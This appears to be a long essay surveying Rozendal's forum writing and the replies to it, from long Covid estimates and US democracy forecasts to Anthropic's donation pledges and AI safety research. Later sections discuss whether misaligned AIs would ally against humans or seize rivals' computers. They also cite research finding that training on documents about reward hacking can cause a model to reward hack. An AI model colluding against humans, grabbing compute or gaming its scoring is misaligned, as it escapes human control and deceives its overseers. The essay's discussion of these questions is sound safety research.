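Few advocates see that as a reason to give up, so most accept that preventing the suffering of beings who do not yet exist is worthwhile. The possible victims of an AI s-risk also do not yet exist, so advocates have little moral ground for setting those risks aside and need some other reason to do so.

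One reader thought the main explanation was practical, since s-risk work on AI is hard to make progress on and earlier attempts had backfired. Their examples were the Singularity Institute, its successor MIRI in its early years, and the early DeepMind and OpenAI. The reader also imagined that an animal advocate might see AI work as fun, very well paid, and supported by vague theories about helping people millions of years from now. But they did not think guesses about motives were useful, because such guesses can explain anything.

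This reply leaves Rozendal's moral point unchallenged and makes the dispute about evidence. An advocate who can't tell whether an AI project will help or harm has a good reason to prefer getting hens out of cages. The record of backfires is stronger evidence against founding another AI company than against s-risk research that doesn't make AI more powerful. Advocates should apply the same caution to their work on animals. Some work on behalf of insects, for instance, even though it is uncertain whether insects can suffer.

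Rozendal has suggested that animal advocates could combine the two concerns by trying to establish a norm against eating meat in space. They would need to persuade only a few astronauts, whose food is already strange, and the norm might last as more people came to live in space. Rozendal said they had no clear idea how this would work, but sketched two possibilities. Settlers might adopt the norm, or animal-free protein might become so well developed in space that insect farming could never compete.

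### Small chances and large wars

The space norm would probably achieve nothing, but Rozendal defends taking such chances in general against critics who accuse EA of taking small probabilities too seriously. Rozendal points out that people also launch startups, enter politics and ask strangers out despite poor odds. Rozendal thinks most of them cope by being overconfident, while EA is "simply more honest" about the odds.

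That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses every long shot, but a weaker one to critics of longtermism. A founder can look up how often startups succeed and will know within a few years how this one is doing. Someone who claims a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the far future has no comparable record to consult and will never find out whether the estimate was right. Rozendal's own warning about calculations under deep uncertainty applies more naturally to that claim than to the founder's odds.

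Rozendal also objects to comparing wars with other problems by counting deaths, often with the implication that war is not so bad. Death counts leave out the injured, who usually outnumber the dead, and the trauma of violence and flight. They also leave out destroyed infrastructure, lost investment and interrupted education, which Rozendal considers the biggest omission. Rozendal suspects, too, that war makes tolerant, democratic institutions less likely to develop. Rozendal presents these points as personal impressions without sources. The general point needs few sources, because the ratio of injuries to deaths clearly differs between problems. It is unclear how much worse this makes war in comparison, since other problems also cause harm that death counts miss.

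### The long Covid estimate

In August 2022 Rozendal had made a similar complaint about Covid-19, arguing that attention to deaths had overshadowed disability. The argument appeared in *Long Covid* (Siebe, 2022), an entry for the Cause Exploration Prizes submitted under a first name only. Rozendal estimated that 120 million people worldwide had symptoms lasting more than three months, with a 70% confidence interval of 60 to 180 million. The estimate extrapolated from a British survey, in which 2.2% of people reported such symptoms, to the rest of the world except China, adjusting only for demographics.

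The number seemed to be growing by about 10 million a month, which would have taken it past 300 million by the end of 2023. Rozendal tentatively compared the problem's scale to that of climate change, and thought it was more neglected and easier to solve. Rozendal disclosed that they were helping a new research organisation that could use $50–100 million, and that they had no biomedical background. A reader doubted that the problem was neglected, because funders had already committed over a billion dollars. Rozendal answered that the main American funder was spending its share slowly and badly.

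John G. Halstead proposed checking estimates of serious long Covid against England's roughly 5,000 professional footballers. If long Covid seriously impaired 0.25% of people, about 13 players should have retired or publicly said they couldn't play, and Halstead knew of none. Rozendal started from a higher rate for that age group, then allowed for recent cases and for players who didn't know what was wrong with them. That left about six players, who Rozendal thought could be missed by chance.

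Halstead's check was stronger than that. If six cases should have reached the news, the chance of seeing none is about one in 400, unless reporters overlooked players in the lower divisions. But footballers are young and fit, and in the British survey people aged 35 to 69 reported the highest rates. Another reader, Lukas Gloor, took the middle view that the risk for healthy young people was well below 2% but might not be below 0.5%.

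In November 2022, Rozendal corrected the forecast, reporting that new cases were falling and becoming less severe, and that many people were recovering within a year. Rozendal now expected the total to level off or fall for a while and then grow slowly.

In some months of the original data, the calculated recovery rate was negative, as low as −11%, because more people reported a year of illness than had reported three months of it nine months earlier. Rozendal first took this to mean that people were slow to recognise their symptoms, but later thought the survey had probably recorded illnesses caused by a second infection as starting with the first. This made new patients look like long-term patients who had not recovered.

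In an undated quick take, Rozendal warns that common estimates of how many people have a condition are often wrong, citing the long Covid literature as an example. Rozendal suspects that institutions and researchers have incentives to exaggerate. The quick take suggests the Global Burden of Disease, a large international set of health estimates, as a possibly better source, though Rozendal had not looked into it. A reader who worked in Uganda found that its figures there usually made sense. The reader also noted that because the burdens of all conditions have to add up to the actual total, researchers can't inflate the estimate for one disease without lowering another.

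## What does Rozendal say about AI risk, AI companies and government?

Rozendal connects their two main worries, AI and American democracy. In a 2025 quick take, Rozendal wrote that the Trump administration was attempting an authoritarian takeover, by which they meant a gradual move towards a situation like Viktor Orbán's Hungary. Rozendal argues that a government that wants to stay in power after losing an election has a reason to rush AI development and cut corners on safety, because it needs an advantage over its opponents at home and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give it a decisive one.

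The argument only works if officials expect superintelligence to arrive before they would have to hand over power. Officials who expect it in 2040 gain nothing by hurrying. Rozendal doubted that Trump believed AGI was near but thought Vice President JD Vance might. Rozendal therefore warned against persuading the administration that AGI was near, and against calling for the government to nationalize AI development, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had done in 2024. A nationalized project would give control of the most powerful AI to the people with the motive to misuse it.

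That advice has a drawback, because officials who don't expect powerful AI have little reason to regulate it either. The timing condition is also easier to meet now than in 2025, since the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast falls well within the presidential term that ends in January 2029.

### What the democracy forecasts measured

Rozendal supported the argument with two questions they had written on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money. Before the 2024 election, 100 traders gave a 37% probability that the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy by the start of 2029. Rozendal later added that the question used the definition of liberal democracy from V-Dem, a project in which political scientists rate countries. In 2025, 37 traders gave a 30% probability of an attempt to seize power if the administration lost legitimate elections. Rozendal's own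 estimate was much higher.

The commenter Larks objected that the first question was about V-Dem's opinion, not democracy. V-Dem's rating of the United States fell sharply as soon as Trump took office in 2017, before he had changed many laws. The fall also looked larger than the effect of abolishing slavery or giving women the vote, which Larks found very implausible. Another reader replied that V-Dem takes leaders' statements into account, and that the fall in 2017 came four years before Trump refused to concede an election. Rozendal admitted having thought V-Dem's method was more rigorous, but said the argument did not depend on the specific probability.

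Larks suggested using prediction markets to measure how certain one party's victory looks well before the 2028 election, since results are usually uncertain in a real democracy but known in advance in a dictatorship. Rozendal liked the idea but preferred to measure a year before the vote, because it takes time to accumulate power. The test has trouble with landslides and with democracies such as Japan, where one party usually wins.

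The second question had a worse problem, because Rozendal would decide the outcome and the rules counted a partisan Supreme Court ruling like *Bush v. Gore*, which ended the recount in the 2000 election, as a yes. Larks pointed out that traders could therefore put the probability at 30% while expecting nothing worse than a repeat of 2000. A former top trader on Manifold called the wording badly biased and said there was no evidence of a takeover. Other readers disputed that, citing attacks on judges and law firms and Trump's talk of a third term.

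Rozendal conceded that including court rulings "muddles the evidence somewhat" and said that, in hindsight, they would have cited a different market. That market gave a 35% chance of a serious attempt by Trump to remain in charge, or about 26% without Rozendal's own bets. Two other markets gave a 25% chance of a failed attempt that was arguably a coup and a 15% chance of Trump remaining in office. Rozendal added these to get 40%.

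A reader contrasted these figures with those on Metaculus, another forecasting site, where 158 forecasters put the chance of Trump keeping supreme executive power past 2028 at 2%. That is compatible with a 30% chance of an attempt if about one attempt in fifteen would succeed, but it is much harder to reconcile with the 15% chance of Trump remaining in office. Rozendal thought a lower chance of success was more realistic, and that Metaculus arguably gave forecasters better incentives on long-term questions.

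None of these markets measured the link to AI. The former top trader thought the incentive to rush was very low and wanted someone to quantify it. Ozzie Gooen, an EA researcher, had some sympathy with the claim about a takeover but was also sceptical of the incentive. If there is a 30% chance that the administration would try to keep power illegitimately, a 30% chance that it would expect superintelligence in time, and a 30% chance that this would make it push development faster, the chance of all three is less than 3%. These numbers are invented, and even 3% could matter when the stakes are this high. But companies and governments already have commercial and military reasons to rush, so the administration's wish to keep power may not speed up development much.

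Rozendal sounded less certain in a later comment, probably from late 2025. They cited one of Manifold's best forecasters, who would not put the chance of a takeover above 5% without seeing something like open defiance of the Supreme Court. Rozendal still thought the administration was removing military safeguards, for example by firing senior officers and military lawyers, and expected any coup to rely on loyal forces such as the National Guard of Republican states. But they wrote that base rates made a coup "still very unlikely", without giving a probability, and called AI a wild card that would probably favour Trump.

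The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, as Reuters noted in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). This didn't settle either Manifold question, since one is about the 2028 election and the other is about V-Dem's view of the country at the start of 2029. The result shows that the opposition could still win a national election, which counts against the most pessimistic reading. But it also gives the administration more reason to expect defeat in 2028, and the incentive Rozendal describes would be strongest when the administration expects to lose.

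Rozendal has criticized Trump's opponents on similar grounds. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer for several OpenAI employees, had encouraged members of the Electoral College to vote against Trump in 2016 despite their states' results. Rozendal considered this an attempt to steal an election and advised against working with Lessig. A reader replied that Lessig had respected the courts' decisions and said he wanted to settle a constitutional question, though the timing suggested a political motive. Rozendal also expected someone to eventually sue AI companies for endangering humanity, and hoped Lessig would not be involved. California sued OpenAI on somewhat similar grounds in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

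### Would the courts weaken an AI regulator?

Rozendal compares many predictions about life after AGI to the flying cars that people imagined in the 1920s. Aviation instead led to EasyJet, a crowded budget airline shaped by physical limits, costs and repeated rounds of regulation. If AI develops in the same way, the powers of its regulators will matter a lot.

In early 2024, Rozendal warned that the Supreme Court might soon narrow or end Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Rozendal thought this would greatly limit a new AI agency. A commenter replied that the doctrine dated only from 1984 and that the United States had effective regulators before then. The commenter added that ending it might even improve safety, because a less cautious administration would find it harder to relax rules without Congress, and thought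 the main question was whether Congress or the regulators would take security more seriously.

Some specialists shared Rozendal's concern. Charlie Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, expected the change to dramatically affect agencies' ability to regulate in several important areas. He noted that Justice Elena Kagan had raised AI when the Court heard the case. The Court overruled Chevron in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts*, thought the decision would make AI harder to regulate, but not impossible.

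Rozendal was right that Chevron deference was in danger, but the effect on AI is less clear. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, the Supreme Court had not used the doctrine to decide a case since 2016, and the ruling's consequences would take years to appear. *Chevron deference is no more. How will this impact AI regulation?* says the greatest difficulty is making do with existing laws. Congress now has to settle more details in advance and grant powers more explicitly.

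Rozendal's example, a new AI agency, may therefore be one of the less vulnerable cases, because Congress would have to pass a law to create it and could write the necessary powers into that law. An old agency trying to apply a decades-old statute to AI has a bigger problem. Courts that defer less to agencies can also restrain a president who abuses those agencies, which is in some tension with Rozendal's fears about the administration.

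### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledges are not legally binding. Rozendal suggested asking or pressing the founders to make them binding. Rozendal cited the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give at least half their wealth to charity. According to a wiki that Gooen generated with Anthropic's model Claude, only 36% of the original signers who have died kept that promise. Gooen advised caution about the wiki's details but also found a published report that supported the general point.

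In a 2026 comment, Rozendal started from an estimate that the donation pledges were worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, or about 10% of the company. A speculative futures market valued Anthropic at $850 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $85 billion. Rozendal checked this valuation against OpenAI's, which was about 28 times its annual recurring revenue. The same multiple of Anthropic's $30 billion in annual recurring revenue gave $840 billion. Also counting investors and employees sympathetic to EA, Rozendal expected $100–200 billion in pledged or intended donations.

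Anthropic's revenue has since grown to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), an annual rate of $68 billion. At 28 times revenue, the company would be worth $1.9 trillion and the pledges about $190 billion. These estimates are probably too high, because investors usually pay a lower multiple when growth slows, and any new shares reduce the founders' percentage stake.

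The proposal looks worthwhile even with the older figure. If the founders would otherwise give a third of the $85 billion, and a binding commitment would make them give all of it, the commitment would add about $57 billion. A 1% chance of success would then be worth $570 million in expected donations.

Gooen replied that many Anthropic employees had already made binding donations. The company had matched employees' gifts, which put a good deal of money into donor-advised funds, where donors can recommend grants but cannot take their money back. These donations make it more likely that large sums will reach charities, but they do not bind the founders.

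Rozendal also worried that the money would have a strong pro-Anthropic bias. Donors who own shares in a company may prefer not to fund its critics, and organisations hoping for grants may withhold criticism. In June 2026, Birnbaum (2025) wrote in a running thread, *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*, that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area were already making funding decisions assuming the money would come soon. He asked for the best case that it would not. One reader liked the idea but thought it was a lot to ask of people who hoped their own organisation might get some of the funding.

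A binding pledge would guarantee the amount but would not solve this problem, because the founders could still choose who receives the money unless they also handed that choice to independent people. In a quick take from about the start of October 2026, on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page, Rozendal said outsiders were understandably confused about how a community so focused on AI safety could have links to a leading AI company. Rozendal wanted a survey of what EAs thought of Anthropic, or at least a good public explanation.

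### How much AI safety research is reliable?

Rozendal expects much AI safety research to be weak for reasons more general than possible bias from money. In a LessWrong comment, Rozendal pointed out that a lot of science is poor and that AI safety has few established methods, which makes bad work hard to recognise. Journalists, advocates and policy groups amplify striking results, which rewards hype over rigour. Many researchers also formed strong opinions before large language models took off. Rozendal included themselves in the problem, as someone who identified with the researchers and knew some of them.

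LessWrong's norms of open criticism might help, but Rozendal did not think they were strong enough. Rozendal also argued that people who believe making AI safe is much harder than making it capable should expect many invalid claims about safety.

For example, suppose researchers test 100 safety methods, and their tests pass 80% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't. If half the methods work, 50 will pass, and 40 of those will work. If only ten work, 26 will pass, and only eight of those will work. The researchers are equally careful in both cases, but most of the methods that pass on the harder problem don't work.

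These are reasons to be suspicious of a paper before reading it, and Rozendal did not go through any papers to check. They expected fields more closely tied to real-world outcomes, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), to do better, but said they did not know the subfields well enough to be more specific.

### Would AIs work together?

Rozendal suggested a reason why AIs with different goals might not join forces against humans, a scenario some people fear. In the modern world, people gain little from dominating other people, because occupying a country is expensive and a conqueror cannot take over the brains of the defeated. An AI could presumably do something close to taking over a rival's brain, by seizing the rival's computers and running itself on them. It would therefore have more to gain from conquest than a human has, and less reason to cooperate.

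A reader objected that totalitarian governments do control whole populations with propaganda and violence, and that AI might make their propaganda more effective. Rozendal replied that this mattered for conflict between AIs and humans but not between AIs, and added that most such governments are bad at creating value, though those with oil income may not need to create it.

The stronger objection is that AIs might find it easier than humans to make and keep agreements. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a theory that very good reasoners would come to think more and more alike, which would help them coordinate. The post presents this as plausible, but its case for an alliance does not depend on it. AIs might also merge, or make millions of copies of themselves with nearly the same values. Rozendal's argument is about what AIs gain by fighting,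 so it does not rule out that they could find a better deal.

A little evidence supports Rozendal's view. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had simple learning algorithms and people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperation was risky. Google DeepMind's *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that a system trained to solve tasks alone, as if its actions did not change the world, will probably not learn to cooperate. But the algorithms in the experiment were far simpler than current AI, and neither work tests whether superintelligent rivals would ally when humans threatened them both. Even if the rivals did not cooperate, people could be caught in the fighting.

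### Stories about well-behaved AI

Rozendal's most practical technical idea was to flood a model's training data with short stories, perhaps in the first person, about superintelligent AI behaving well. They asked whether anyone had considered this, calling it possibly "a stupid question". A model trained on enough of these stories might develop a strong intuition that such AIs behave this way. Rozendal also suggested removing stories of bad behaviour, assuming that the ratio of good to bad stories would matter. One possible drawback they saw was that the model might misjudge AIs that had not had the same training.

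Rozendal found that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had recently done very similar work and shown that training a model on documents about reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring, could cause it to reward hack. Rozendal proposed trying their own idea as a research project first, since it might require training a model from scratch.

Anthropic has since tested something close to it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well, or on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, improved their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. This supports Rozendal's hunch that broad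 lessons about how an AI should behave can work better than training it on particular situations.

It doesn't show that stories would be enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some kinds of training can generalize well while most do not. But a superintelligence would face situations very unlike any story a human had written, where poor generalization would do the most harm.

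Rozendal also had a "shallow take" that AI developers should rely less on negative reinforcement, since experts on children and animals have largely moved away from it. The comparison may not carry over to language models. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which emphasizing negative reinforcement helped models find correct answers over repeated attempts.

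### A change of mind about reasoning models

In 2025 Rozendal briefly thought that one paper had weakened the case for short AI timelines. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a common way of training models to reason. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The paper compared trained models with their base models, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct.

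Trained models did better when k, the number of attempts, was small, but base models overtook them when k was large. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average success on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model can no longer solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new reasoning abilities.

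Rozendal had hoped, or feared, that reasoning models could slowly work out good actions and that developers could then train faster models to take those actions directly. Repeating this cycle would produce ever better AI. If the reasoning step added nothing new, the cycle would stall, which Rozendal called "quite bearish for AI timelines". They still thought AGI might arrive within a few years, because they saw planning and tool use as bigger bottlenecks than reasoning.

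Then someone pointed out that the paper had tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The biggest gains had come from much larger models, and some researchers believed the training worked properly only above a certain size. Rozendal added a correction saying this substantially weakened the findings.

The correction was justified, but later work found a problem unrelated to size. Chen and colleagues used a model with only 7 billion parameters and found that training did enable it to solve some new problems. This didn't show in aggregate scores because the model lost the ability to solve an even larger number. It trained mostly on problems it could already solve, which made its answers less varied. When the researchers trained it only on problems where it had failed every attempt, its score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

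The distinction between finding old solutions and learning new ones may also matter less than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a model must get every step right to solve a long problem. With 50 steps and 80% reliability on each, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% reliability, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

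Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary training can expand a model's abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) maintains that, without outside help, ordinary training mainly reweights what the base model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and therefore proposes a curriculum.

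The bearish forecast has held up less well than the paper. OpenAI announced gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a general-purpose reasoning model, and by September 2026 *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) had published a method for training a model for olympiad mathematics. In October, OpenAI released manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Reasoning kept improving despite whatever limit Yue and colleagues found in small models, though these results do not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger base models or other methods.
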